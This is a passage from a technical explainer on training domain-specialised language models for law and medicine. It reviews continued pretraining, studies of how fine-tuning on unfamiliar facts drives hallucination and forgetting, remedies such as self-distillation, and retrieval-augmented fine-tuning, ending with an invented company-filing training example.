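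The model may also lose its ability to follow instructions, because judgments and journal articles contain no requests from a user. The developer can repeat the supervised fine-tuning that taught the model to answer. A cheaper option, which Doll and colleagues used in both studies, is to merge the retrained model with the original. For each block of parameters, A in the original and B in the retrained model, the software calculates

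merged = [sin((1 − t)θ) × A + sin(tθ) × B] / sin θ

where θ is the angle between A and B, considered as directions in a space with one dimension for each parameter. At t = 0 the result is the original block and at t = 1 it is the retrained one. Doll and colleagues varied t from layer to layer, and set it to 0.5 for parameters outside the two main types of layer.

Neither German study found that the merged models had forgotten general knowledge. In the first study, however, the merged medical version of Mistral 7B mixed languages in 207 of its answers to 216 medical questions, compared with 12 for the original model. A German hospital could hardly use such a model, even if it did well in exams. The same method caused no such problem in Qwen2.5 7B, so a developer can't assume that what worked on one model will work on another.

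### Why developers want specialised models

Advocates of this training argue that general models reason well but don't know enough about specific professions. Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, first tried fine-tuning and retrieval. Its co-founder Winston Weinberg, a former litigator, said retrieval alone could answer simple questions about areas of law an attorney didn't know, but that this was of little use to most attorneys. Litigators want cases that will support an argument, and these are hard to search for without already knowing the field. Harvey therefore wanted a model that had learned the case law and ways of reasoning about it.

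Hospitals have a different reason. Data protection rules may prevent them from sending records to an outside company, so they need a model small enough to run on their own computers. Small models start with less knowledge and have more to gain from specialised training. Advocates can also cite Malaquias Junior and colleagues who, according to the second German study, trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on Portuguese legal, medical and accounting texts. The specialised version beat the general one at every size for the same amount of computing. The test measured how well the models predicted the right answers to multiple-choice questions, so it supports the claim about knowledge but doesn't test the claim about hallucination.

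### Harvey's case-law model

The best-known commercial example is the custom version of GPT-4 that OpenAI and Harvey built when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model. According to OpenAI's customer story *Harvey*, the companies began with cases from Delaware and expanded to all US case law, adding the equivalent of 10 billion tokens. Harvey then showed attorneys from ten of the largest law firms answers from the custom model and GPT-4 side by side. They preferred the custom model's answer 97% of the time, and OpenAI reported an "83% increase in factual responses".

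OpenAI did not define a factual response, give the number of questions, or say who graded the answers. If the figure means that the share of factual answers rose by 83% relative to GPT-4's share, GPT-4's share can't have been above 55%, because the new share would exceed 100%. The share could have risen from 50% to 92%, or from 20% to 37%. In the second case, most answers would still contain an error. If the graders counted factual statements, longer answers would have raised the total without any improvement in accuracy.

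Weinberg said that attorneys usually preferred the custom model because its answer was "longer, more complete" and covered more of the relevant cases. That is useful to a lawyer, but the preference doesn't show how many of the attorneys looked up the citations. Weinberg also said the model does not make up cases and that "every sentence is actually supported with the case it's citing". That claim came without a published error count, and studies of other legal research products have found errors despite similar assurances.

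OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Harvey reported that o1 did better than other general models on BigLaw Bench, Harvey's own set of legal tasks, and in comparisons by its lawyers, but not as well as Harvey's specialised assistant models. Artificial Lawyer's *GPT-5 Tops Harvey’s BigLaw Bench Eval* (2025) reported that by August of that year GPT-5 had scored 89.22% on the same benchmark and o3, another general OpenAI model, had scored 84.13%. Harvey's chart compared only OpenAI's models and had no score for Harvey's own, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 had overtaken the specialised system. Harvey was still planning to use GPT-5 to coordinate its research and drafting tools. BigLaw Bench deducts points for hallucinations and other errors, but its single percentage score doesn't show those deductions separately.

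In 2026 Harvey went back to training its own model, using a different method. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes a version of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify. Harvey trained it on about 1,750 simulated assignments instead of having it predict more case law. Each assignment included a short request from a partner, a client's files and a checklist, which averaged 50 items. Another model marked the finished work against the checklist, and training made high-scoring behaviour more likely.

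Tenet completed almost twice as many unseen tasks as the original Kimi K3 on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, a gain of 9 percentage points. These figures imply a rise from roughly 10% to 19%, so Tenet still missed at least one requirement in about four fifths of the tasks. The gain on contract work was 2 points. Tenet's scores on tests of legal knowledge remained strong, which Harvey presents as a sign that training for long assignments did not harm the model's existing knowledge.

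Harvey published no hallucination rate for Tenet. Some checklist items concern facts and citations, so a fabrication would lower the model's score where an item covered it. But the reward Harvey describes adds up the requirements met and the legal issues solved, with a bonus for perfect work, and has no separate penalty for an invented statement that no item covers.

One of Harvey's side projects is closer to the original case-law idea. Harvey and a company called Engram trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to store information about a fictional law firm's files in its parameters and in written notes. The model could still search the files, and the training helped it search in the right places. It met over 15% more of the checklist requirements when searching for relevant past work, and used 58% fewer tokens in completed tasks.

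### Medical models against their own base models

Comparing a new medical model with an older or smaller general one can make the medical training look better than it is. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, avoided this by comparing each of ten medical models with the general model it was built from. The two models in each pair had the same architecture and size and differed only in the medical training. The medical models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are out of date, but few later studies have matched this design.

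Jeong and colleagues chose the best prompt for each model separately, because a prompt that suits the medical model may lower the base model's score. They also tested whether each difference in scores could be due to chance. None of the developers of the nine model families they reviewed had done so, and three had not compared their model with its base model at all.

For questions about clinical notes, Jeong and colleagues put three solved examples in the prompt. The medical model did significantly better in 26.7% of comparisons, significantly worse in 56.7%, and tied in the rest. Medical training did help on exam-style questions when both models then had supervised fine-tuning on such questions, but by only 1.6% on average.

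One likely reason is that most of the medical models had trained on research articles, which look nothing like clinical notes full of abbreviations and typing errors. Jeong and colleagues also point out that developers rarely disclose what their general models trained on. Those models may already have trained on the same articles, in which case training on them again would add little.

Jeong and colleagues measured accuracy, using only questions with a fixed set of possible answers. A model that answers wrongly lacks knowledge or reasons badly, but its answers can't show whether it would add a false diagnosis to a discharge summary.

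The first German study reports better results. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of German medical exam questions. For the control in the third row, Doll and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on an equal amount of random German web text, less than 1% of which was medical.

| Model and training text | Original | After training | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, medical | 49.7% | 56.3% | 56.5% |
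| Qwen2.5 7B, medical | 59.1% | 64.9% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, random German | 59.1% | 61.7% | 62.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B, medical | 71.9% | 73.5% | 74.9% |

After merging, training on the random text raised the score by 3.9 points, and training on the medical text raised it by 6.2. More than half of the benefit of medical training may therefore have come from additional training in German. The remaining 2.3 points are not much more than the margin of error on each score, about 1.6 points. The method will probably help an English-language hospital less than the second row suggests.

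Doll and colleagues are among the few to have looked for hallucinations as well. They used GPT-4.1 to check each model's answers to the 216 questions for 14 kinds of fault. Hallucination, contradiction and overconfidence became less common in both 7B models after medical training and merging. Their answers also became longer, so the improvement did not come from shorter answers. The counts did not change significantly in the 24B model, which already had few faults. Another model compared the answers of the two 24B versions and judged the original's to be better, even though the medical version had done better in the exams.

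No doctor checked these judgements, but the results are the most direct evidence here that continued pretraining can reduce hallucination. They also suggest that the benefit shrinks as the starting model improves.

### Sounding expert before knowing more

The second German study followed eight Qwen models, with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, through 18 stages of training. At each stage, Doll and colleagues tested the model's knowledge with exam questions and had GPT-5-mini compare its free-text answers with the original model's. They fitted a curve to each series of scores,

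gain after c tokens = G × (1 − e^(−c/τ))

in which G is the eventual gain and τ sets how quickly the model approaches it. The curve reaches 90% of G at c = 2.3τ. For the judge's preferences, the median model got there after 1.7 billion tokens. For exam accuracy, it took 3.5 billion. By the time a typical model had gained nearly all the approval it was going to get, it would have made only about two thirds of its eventual gain in knowledge.

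The judge's separate scores for helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early, while its scores for factuality kept improving until the end of training. The models' word choice, which the researchers measured without a judge, also settled early, after 1.9 billion tokens. With only six models in the comparison, the difference in speed narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06), so the figures suggest only a tendency.

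A developer who stops training when reviewers are satisfied could end up with a model that writes like a consultant but has gained little knowledge. Harvey's 97% preference rate doesn't rule this out for its case-law model, although experienced attorneys should be better than GPT-5-mini at telling style from knowledge.

The German models did worse on tests with stricter marking. On HealthBench, which scores answers to health questions against criteria written by doctors, only two of the eight models scored higher after training than before. Doll and colleagues conclude that continued pretraining alone is unlikely to be the best tool where factual precision matters most, and they recommend combining it with retrieval.

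### Specialised and general models compared

General models have often performed better than specialized ones among the whole products a software buyer can choose from. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (Alshahrani and Behzad, 2026) reviews a 2025 evaluation of seven general models and four medical ones on seven tasks designed to provoke medical hallucinations. The median general model's responses were free of hallucinations 76.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the median medical model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 87.6%, while medical models such as Google's MedGemma ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%.

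Alshahrani and Behzad interpret the gap as a sign that narrow medical training can itself make a model invent things. The evaluation can't establish that, because the two groups differed in much more than medical training. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the largest and newest commercial models of its time, while MedGemma is small enough to download. Researchers would have to compare models of similar size and age to isolate the effect of the training.

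*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) includes figures for four models of nearly the same size. The table gives the share of each model's answers that counted as hallucinations, overall and on three of the question sets. The first three models are medical and the last is general.

| Model | Built on | Overall | MedMCQA | MedQA | PubMedQA (artificial) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | Llama | 57.3% | 71.3% | 74.6% | 7.2% |
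| Meditron-7B | Llama 2 | 55.7% | 71.1% | 74.2% | 4.7% |
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral 7B | 44.6% | 61.4% | 57.4% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama 3.1 | 20.8% | 22.4% | 29.4% | 1.8% |

The age of the underlying general models might explain this gap, though their size can't. The overall rates match the order in which those models came out, from Llama in early 2023 to Llama 3.1 in mid-2024. The Llama 3.1 model had also learned to follow instructions, which helps in any test. Jeong and colleagues mention a similar case on a public leaderboard, where the general Llama 3 8B beat an older medical model with 70 billion parameters.

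The table also shows how easily a measure of accuracy can be mistaken for a measure of hallucination. MedMCQA and MedQA are multiple-choice exams, and random guessing among four options gives a wrong answer 75% of the time. The rates in the table probably count wrong choices. If so, two of the medical models did barely better than guessing, and their scores reflect a lack of knowledge more than a tendency to fabricate.

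Another test, described in heise online's *Medical False Statements*, presented models with invented medical claims. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of them, and the article concluded that medical training does not automatically make a model safer. That conclusion is fair, but Gemma-3-4b-it, which the article says accepted over 60%, is a small general model. Its failure has nothing to do with medical training and probably reflects its size. The medical model MediPhi accepted none, because it refused to answer almost everything.

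When researchers do match the models, the medical one sometimes wins. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* compares the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma with Gemma 3 4B, the general model it was built from. Three doctors rated each answer to a set of open-ended medical questions and found 15.4% of MedGemma's inaccurate, against 18.5% of Gemma's. The difference is modest, and such ratings vary from doctor to doctor. But it is in the opposite direction to the 25-point gap between the medians, which suggests that most of that gap comes from size, age and the quality of the general models' training.

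Medical training can still make hallucination worse. *MedVH*, a benchmark for models that interpret medical images, has six types of task designed to elicit hallucinations. Medical models hallucinated more than general ones on these tasks, although they did better on standard medical tasks. The medical models were fine-tuned on small datasets, and learning to name what is in a scan may not teach a model to reject a question about something that isn't there. A hospital that chose among these models by accuracy on standard tasks could end up with one that hallucinates more.

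Medical training also gives models no clear advantage in spotting other models' errors. *MedHallu* (2025) tested models on 10,000 medical questions paired with hallucinated answers. General models could outperform medically fine-tuned ones when they received relevant background knowledge with the question. Letting models answer "not sure" made their verdicts more precise.

The evaluation of 11 models also included a survey of 70 clinicians. Of those who answered, 91.8% had encountered a medical hallucination and 84.7% thought that such errors could harm patients. The survey does not measure how often hallucinations occur, because a clinician who had seen only one would count toward the 91.8%.

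Doctors also audited the hallucinations that remained in the evaluation and attributed between 64% and 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, rather than missing knowledge. If the doctors are right, training on more medical text would not fix most of these errors. For example, a model that confuses a drug's side effect with the illness it was prescribed for may know plenty about both, but it needs to work out from the patient's record which came first. Asking models to write out their reasoning significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. Alshahrani and Behzad's abstract describes this as a reduction of up to 86.4%, which is a much stronger claim.

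## Fine-tuning on expert answers and the problem of new facts

Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers uses far less text than continued pretraining. A law firm might collect several thousand client questions and the answers its partners approved. Training on these pairs uses the same next-word prediction as continued pretraining, but usually counts only the words of the answer towards the loss.

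Fine-tuning most visibly changes the format of a model's answers. In slides for a course on human feedback training, Lambert gives the fine-tuned model Tülu 3 405B the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The model replies with a complete sentence naming George W. Bush and adds the dates of his two terms.

Expert answers also teach terminology and tasks, such as sorting contract clauses by type or writing up a scan under the headings a hospital uses. They are a more doubtful way to teach facts. In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues built a competitive assistant from only 1,000 well-chosen examples. They proposed that a model gains almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training only selects a format and tone. Lambert now treats that strong claim as part of the field's history. Experiments better support the narrower claim that models learn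 new facts slowly in fine-tuning. They also show that learning those facts can damage the model's existing knowledge.

### Copying answers the model does not know

In a 2023 talk, John Schulman, then at OpenAI, argued that copying expert answers can teach a model to hallucinate. The Decoder reported his example, in which an expert correctly answers "Solo" to a training question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. If the pretraining text never mentioned the film, the model has no basis for that answer, and training makes it more likely to name a film anyway. The expert cannot tell which facts the model has learned. Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, had already traced the problem to cases where a human demonstrator has information that the model lacks.

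Goldberg (2023) argues in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that the effect of training on an answer depends on whether the model already knows it. If it does, training strengthens the link between the question and that knowledge. If it doesn't, the model may memorise the question and answer, which does little harm but also little good, since users will ask other questions. Or it may generalise from the example and learn to produce plausible answers without knowledge. Developers want their training to generalise, so they can't count on the model only memorising.

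The same reasoning applies when a developer trains a small model to copy a stronger model's answers. This training teaches the small model to state facts that only the stronger model had learned. The small model may also learn to abstain on questions it could have answered, because the stronger model could not answer them. Supplying a document with the task mostly avoids the problem, since the model can find the answer in the text.

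Goldberg writes that the argument "provably holds", but he gives no proof, and readers objected in the comments. Some argued that training all of a model's parameters should add the missing fact to its knowledge, just as pretraining would. Another cited OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, which showed that models trained only with supervised fine-tuning hallucinated less than models also trained with human feedback. Someone else replied that this was true only of the largest model. To settle the question, researchers had to find out what a model knew before they fine-tuned it.

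### Sorting facts into known and unknown

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, did this with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model now several generations old. They used short questions built from Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded a company. For each question they wrote ten prompts, each with four solved examples of the same type. They collected 17 answers per prompt, one by taking the most probable token at every step and 16 by random sampling, which gave 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four groups.

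| Group | How the model answered | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer right for all ten prompts | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer right for some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | Most probable answer never right, but some random samples right | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers right | 36% |

Asked where Benedict is, for example, the model offered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the right answer, Hubbard County.

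Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions with their correct answers. They varied the share of unknown facts from none to all, while keeping the mix of question types the same. The test questions shared no people, places or answers with the training questions, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining. A drop in accuracy would therefore mean that the model had become worse at using that knowledge.

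The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. Its accuracy on a separate validation set peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training set, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, deleting the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy. If training continued for 50 passes, by which time the model had learned all the examples, the unknown ones lowered its accuracy substantially. After training on unknown examples alone, the model's accuracy on highly known test questions was 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% at the end.

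A simple equation fitted the results of all the mixtures well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same ratio for unknown examples. Each new fact the model learned therefore lowered accuracy slightly more than each known one raised it. The effect extended to seven types of question that the training set did not include. For example, learning the locations of obscure places made the model somewhat less accurate on questions about who founded companies. The coefficient for unknown facts was only −3.0 across these seven types.

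These results partly support Schulman's argument. New facts in fine-tuning did lead to more wrong answers, but only once the model had learned them. The readers who expected full training to add the missing facts were also partly right. It did add them, but the model lost other facts.

Training only on maybe-known facts, which the model answers correctly only some of the time, gave 43.6% accuracy on the whole test set, compared with 40.5% for training only on highly known facts. The difference came mainly from test questions about other maybe-known facts. Training on such facts seems to help a model recall others like them, which is evidence that fine-tuning changes more than style.

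Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown, the model trained this way answered 58.7% of test questions at the early stopping point and got 61.8% of those right. Without the replacement, the model answered every question and got 43.0% right. The replacement reduced the share of all questions answered wrongly from 57% to about 22%, but it also reduced the share answered correctly to about 36%. The model trained with the replacement barely deteriorated with longer training.

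### Copying the form of unfamiliar answers

Schulman was mainly concerned with questions that a model can't answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied those directly. They suggest that when a model can't connect a training question with its answer, it can still lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like. The result is a "blind guess", the distribution of answers P that minimises

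Σ loss(P, answer)

where the sum covers only the unfamiliar training examples. The question itself does not appear in the formula, so the guess is the same for every unfamiliar question.

They tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. The models trained on these two sets behaved alike on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's choices approached an even spread and the second's approached half B and half C, even when the right answer was A or D.

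A test with short written answers had a similar outcome. A model trained with real answers to the unfamiliar examples gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A second model, trained with "I don't know" in place of those answers, increasingly abstained. Kang and colleagues then gave a third model the same number of "I don't know" labels but attached them to random examples. It abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions, so the benefit depended on attaching the labels to unfamiliar examples.

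This could explain why fabricated citations look so convincing. If a firm's answers on obscure points of law always end with a case name, a year and a page number, the model's blind guess on such a point will include all three. This can happen even when the training data is accurate. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related finding, that names from newly learned facts become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

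### Keeping old facts while learning new ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the 2024 experiment on newer open models and looked for ways to prevent the damage. Most of their results come from the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. The researchers trained it on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, and held back other highly known facts for testing. Each training fact answered a question about which country a place is in, a capital, or a work's language or country of origin.

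Within one or two passes, the model had learned the question format and got 93% of the held-out facts right. That figure fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. Accuracy stayed at about 96% when the model was trained on the 8,000 known facts alone, so the drop came from the new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

Their main remedy is self-distillation, in which an earlier copy of the model limits how far its predictions can move. They first train the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learns the format, and freeze a copy, called the teacher. They then continue training on all the facts with the loss

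L = L_task + λ × L_distill

where L_task is the ordinary next-word loss. L_distill compares the probabilities that the teacher and the current model give to each possible next token w, and averages the result over the tokens of the training examples:

L_distill = τ² × average of Σ p_teacher(w) × ln[p_teacher(w) / p_model(w)]

The temperature τ adjusts both sets of probabilities before the comparison, and a value below 1 gives more weight to the most likely tokens. Kaplan and colleagues set τ to 0.5 and λ to 1.

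Suppose a training question asks which country Lyon is in, and the teacher gives France a probability of 90%, Italy 1% and everything else 9%. If the current model gives the same probabilities, the sum is zero. If learning new facts has shifted them to 40% for France, 50% for Italy and 10% for the rest, the sum is about 0.68, ignoring temperature. Training then raises the probability of France again. On an unknown fact, the two parts of the loss conflict, but the model can still learn the new answer. The model learned 93.4% of the new facts, and its accuracy on held-out facts ended only about 2 points below its peak.

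The table compares this with other approaches in the same setting. LoRA is a popular method that uses fewer computing resources because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Attention layers pass information between the words of a text. Feed-forward layers process each position separately and store many of the associations between names and facts.

| Training | New facts learned | Held-out known facts right |
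|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| LoRA, best setting | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All parameters, known facts only | none supplied | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers preserved the model's existing knowledge because the model learned hardly any new facts. It still learned the task, with 94.6% accuracy on the training facts it already knew. This method suits a developer who only wants the model to adopt a house style.

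Self-distillation also worked on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. These models retained 85% to 86% of the held-out facts after ordinary fine-tuning, about 95% after self-distillation, and 95% to 97% after training on known facts alone. The attention-only method is less certain to work at this size. Kaplan and colleagues write in an appendix that training the whole attention block was not enough to prevent forgetting, and that they had to train only a single part of it. They give detailed figures only for the small model, where training the whole block worked as well as training any part.

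Accuracy fell more on facts that the model knew less firmly. In the small model, ordinary fine-tuning cut accuracy on maybe-known facts from about 64% to 43%, whereas self-distillation kept it at about 58%. Training only on highly known facts cut accuracy on weakly known facts from around 16% to 5%, which was lower than after ordinary fine-tuning on the full mixture. Like the 2024 results, this suggests that training a model only on facts it knows well makes it worse at recalling facts it knows less well.

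Few developers train on bare lists of facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. They tested its recall of facts it had known before fine-tuning, and used a larger model to judge its responses to 200 instructions against reference answers. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of responses preferred to the reference answers from about 39% to 50.5%. Self-distillation raised it to 52.3% and attention-only training to 47.2%, though repeated tests of the model before fine-tuning varied by a percentage point or two.

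Recall at the end of training was 79.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. The paper reports that ordinary fine-tuning lost 7.4 points, measured from the 86.9% peak it reached after three of its five passes. Compared with the model before fine-tuning, the loss was 2.6 points, or about six of the 229 test questions. Stopping after the third pass would have avoided this loss. The remedies do seem to work on realistic data, but they prevented much less harm there than in the controlled experiment.

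### Copied behaviour, limited capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations for the loss of old facts. The first, Schulman's, is that the model learns to imitate answering whether or not it has the relevant knowledge. If so, any facts new to the model should cause similar damage, whatever names they contain. The second is that a model has limited room, so new facts replace old ones. The damage should then grow with the number of new facts, also regardless of the names. The third is interference: the model represents similar names in similar ways, so changing the representation of one name disrupts those of similar names.

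To separate these, they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in every case. Learning a million name-like places lowered its accuracy on held-out facts about real places by about 39 points, while learning a million random identifiers lowered it by about 4.

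When Kaplan and colleagues replaced one or two pieces of each invented name with random characters, the results fell in between. They also measured how similar the untrained model's internal representation of each name was to its representations of real cities. The table gives the results for 10,000 new facts. A similarity of 1 would mean that the representations point in the same direction.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on held-out facts |
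|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Fully name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

These results are hard to explain by limited capacity, since a million identifiers should fill a model as effectively as a million names. Kaplan and colleagues also tracked how far the internal representations of real places moved during training. By their measure, the representations moved about 11% with name-like places, but only about 5% with random identifiers or with self-distillation on name-like places. Nearly all of that 5% shift happened while the model was learning the question format.

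A simplified mathematical model of memory shows how interference could work. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the change in its score for Greece when someone asks about Milan is roughly

learning rate × strength of the push towards Greece × overlap between Bergadena and Milan

When the model learns many new facts, the disturbance to its answer about Milan grows with the square root of S, where S is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with Milan. The model still answers "Italy" if its preference for Italy is large compared with this disturbance. This is consistent with the model forgetting more of the facts it was less sure of.

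The researchers offer this model as a guide to which facts are most at risk, and it can only be a guide. If we treat the similarities in the table as overlap, S is at least 200,000 for a million random identifiers and at most 10,000 for 10,000 name-like places. The identifiers should therefore do more damage, but they caused a drop of 4 points, while the names caused a drop of 10.

The evidence for interference is good, but it does not rule out Schulman's argument. The model could answer all the held-out questions before training, so the experiment could not show whether training made it more likely to guess on questions it couldn't answer. Kang and colleagues tested this and found that models do copy the form of answers they can't connect to a question. A model might also treat "Loc_" as a sign of a special kind of question and apply its new behaviour only to those questions. Both mechanisms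 may operate at once, with interference damaging old knowledge and copied behaviour determining what the model says when it lacks knowledge.

### What this means for 10,000 expert answers

Suppose a firm has 10,000 answers written by its experts, and 2,000 of them depend on a fact that the model doesn't know. By the 2024 equation, learning those 2,000 facts would lower the model's accuracy on other questions by 8.3 × 0.2, or about 1.7 points. Kaplan and colleagues measured a 15-point loss, but half the material in their training set was new to the model, and they tested it on questions it had almost always answered correctly. The firm's loss could fall outside this range, because these experiments used short answers about places, people and works, and Kaplan and colleagues' models had at most 8 billion parameters. None of the experiments used legal or medical material, or a model as large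 as those that firms now rent from the large developers.

Professional answers are also much longer, which makes new facts harder to remove. If each answer makes 20 claims, and 3% of all claims are new to the model and distributed at random, about 46% of the answers will contain at least one new claim. Discarding those answers would remove nearly half the collection. Checking each of 200,000 claims with the 2024 procedure would take 170 model responses per claim, or 34 million in total, and each response would still have to be judged right or wrong. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that their method would need adapting for long answers.

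Expert answers are likely to contain facts the model does not know, because experts look things up as they write. Gekhman and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and others in which a model fine-tuned on answers written with retrieval was less factual than one fine-tuned on answers written without it. The retrieved text had probably introduced facts the model did not know. A partner who consults the law reports while writing answers would also introduce such facts. The interference results suggest that new judgments and clients with ordinary names would do the most damage, because their names resemble ones the model already knows, although nobody has tested this on case names.

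How the firm should train the model depends on its goal. If it wants consistent memoranda, it can train briefly and rely on retrieval for the facts. The model in the controlled experiment learned the format within two passes, before it absorbed many new facts. The firm can also train only the attention layers, if a trial shows that this works on its chosen model. The training set should include some answers that the model gets right only some of the time, since training only on facts it reliably knows seems to make it worse on others.

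If the model has to learn the new facts itself, for example because it will run without access to the firm's files, brief training won't be enough. Self-distillation is then the option best supported by evidence, though it requires keeping a second copy of the model and running both on every training example. LoRA alone gave only modest protection.

Continued pretraining is another possibility. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue in *PretrainRL* that it is the right stage for adding facts because models are harder to change after later training. In their tests on PopQA, a set of factual questions, continued pretraining raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 13% to 30% but lowered that of Llama 3 8B from 24% to 13%. Adding a step that made the models' most likely wrong answers less probable raised accuracy to 38% for Qwen and 50% for Llama.

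Whichever method it chooses, the firm needs a test for forgetting. Before training, it can collect about 500 professional questions that the original model answers correctly, including some it gets right only part of the time, and keep them out of the training set. It can then ask them again after every pass through the training data. The margin of error is roughly 3 points when accuracy is near 90%, so the test would clearly show a 15-point loss but could miss a 2-point one. The firm also needs a separate set of questions that the model cannot answer, because a model can keep all its old knowledge and still invent a citation for a case it has never encountered.

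## Fine-tuning models to stay within supplied documents

A developer can avoid much of the damage that new facts cause if each training question comes with documents that contain those facts. With enough examples, the model should learn to find the relevant passage, rely on it and ignore the rest.

Retrieval alone doesn't teach a model to stay within the supplied documents, because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The model still uses documents the way its earlier training taught it to, so it may answer from memory or take a figure from the wrong passage. Developers normally combine retrieval with fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned model still receives retrieved documents with each question.

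### Retrieval-augmented fine-tuning

*RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) compares retrieval alone to taking an open-book exam without studying. Its method, retrieval-augmented fine-tuning, trains the model to answer questions using supplied documents. For each question, the developer finds a document that contains the answer and adds several that don't, usually four. A stronger model receives the question, the relevant document and the correct answer, and writes out the reasoning that connects them, with markers around each passage it quotes. The developer then uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning to train the model to reproduce that reasoning and answer.

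Zhang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B, a small model now several generations old. The table gives its accuracy on yes-or-no questions about medical research (PubMed), questions that require several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA), and two tests of writing software commands from documentation.

| Training and prompt | PubMed | HotpotQA | Hugging Face | TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, with documents | 58.8% | 0.03% | 26.4% | 43.1% |
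| Fine-tuned without documents, tested without them | 59.7% | 6.4% | 61.1% | 86.6% |
| Fine-tuned without documents, tested with them | 71.6% | 4.4% | 42.6% | 60.3% |
| RAFT, with documents | 73.3% | 35.3% | 74.0% | 86.9% |

Giving documents to a model that had trained without them lowered its accuracy on three of these four tests. A firm that fine-tunes on bare questions and answers, then adds retrieval later, could have the same problem. In one example, a question asked for a screenwriter's name. The model trained without documents answered with the title of one of his films, while the RAFT model gave his name.

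The gains over the original model come partly from answer format. Zhang and colleagues attribute that model's poor scores to an answering style that didn't match the reference answers, which would explain why it got almost nothing right on HotpotQA. Written reasoning also helped on most tests, raising accuracy on HotpotQA from 25.6% to 35.3%.

The researchers measured accuracy rather than hallucination, and one part of their method could make hallucination worse. They removed the relevant document from some training examples but kept the same answer, so that the model would memorise it. The best share of examples to leave intact ranged from 40% to 100% across three sets of questions. When the document is removed, the answer quotes a source the model can't see, which is what a lawyer or doctor wants to prevent. These examples also bring back the problem of new facts, since the model has to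 give an answer that isn't in the prompt.

### A training example from a company filing

The example below follows the RAFT layout, using an invented company, Northmere Tools.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | By how much did Northmere's research and development expense rise in 2025? |
| Relevant passage | Northmere, 2025 annual report: "Research and development expense was $48.2 million in 2025 and $41.7 million in 2024." |
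| Irrelevant passage 1 | Northmere, 2025 annual report: "Capital expenditure was $52.0 million in 2025 and $47.5 million in 2024." |
| Irrelevant passage 2 | Northmere, 2024 annual report: "Research and development expense was $41.7 million in 2024 and $38.4 million in 2023." |
| Irrelevant passage 3 | Northmere, 2025 annual report: "We expect research and development expense to increase in 2026." |
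| Irrelevant passage 4 | Calder Instruments, 2025 annual report: "Research and development expense rose by $9.1 million in 2025." |
| Answer to learn | The 2025 annual report states: "Research and development expense was $48.2 million in 2025 and $41.7 million in 2024." The increase was $48.2 million − $41.7 million = $6.5 million, or 15.6%. |

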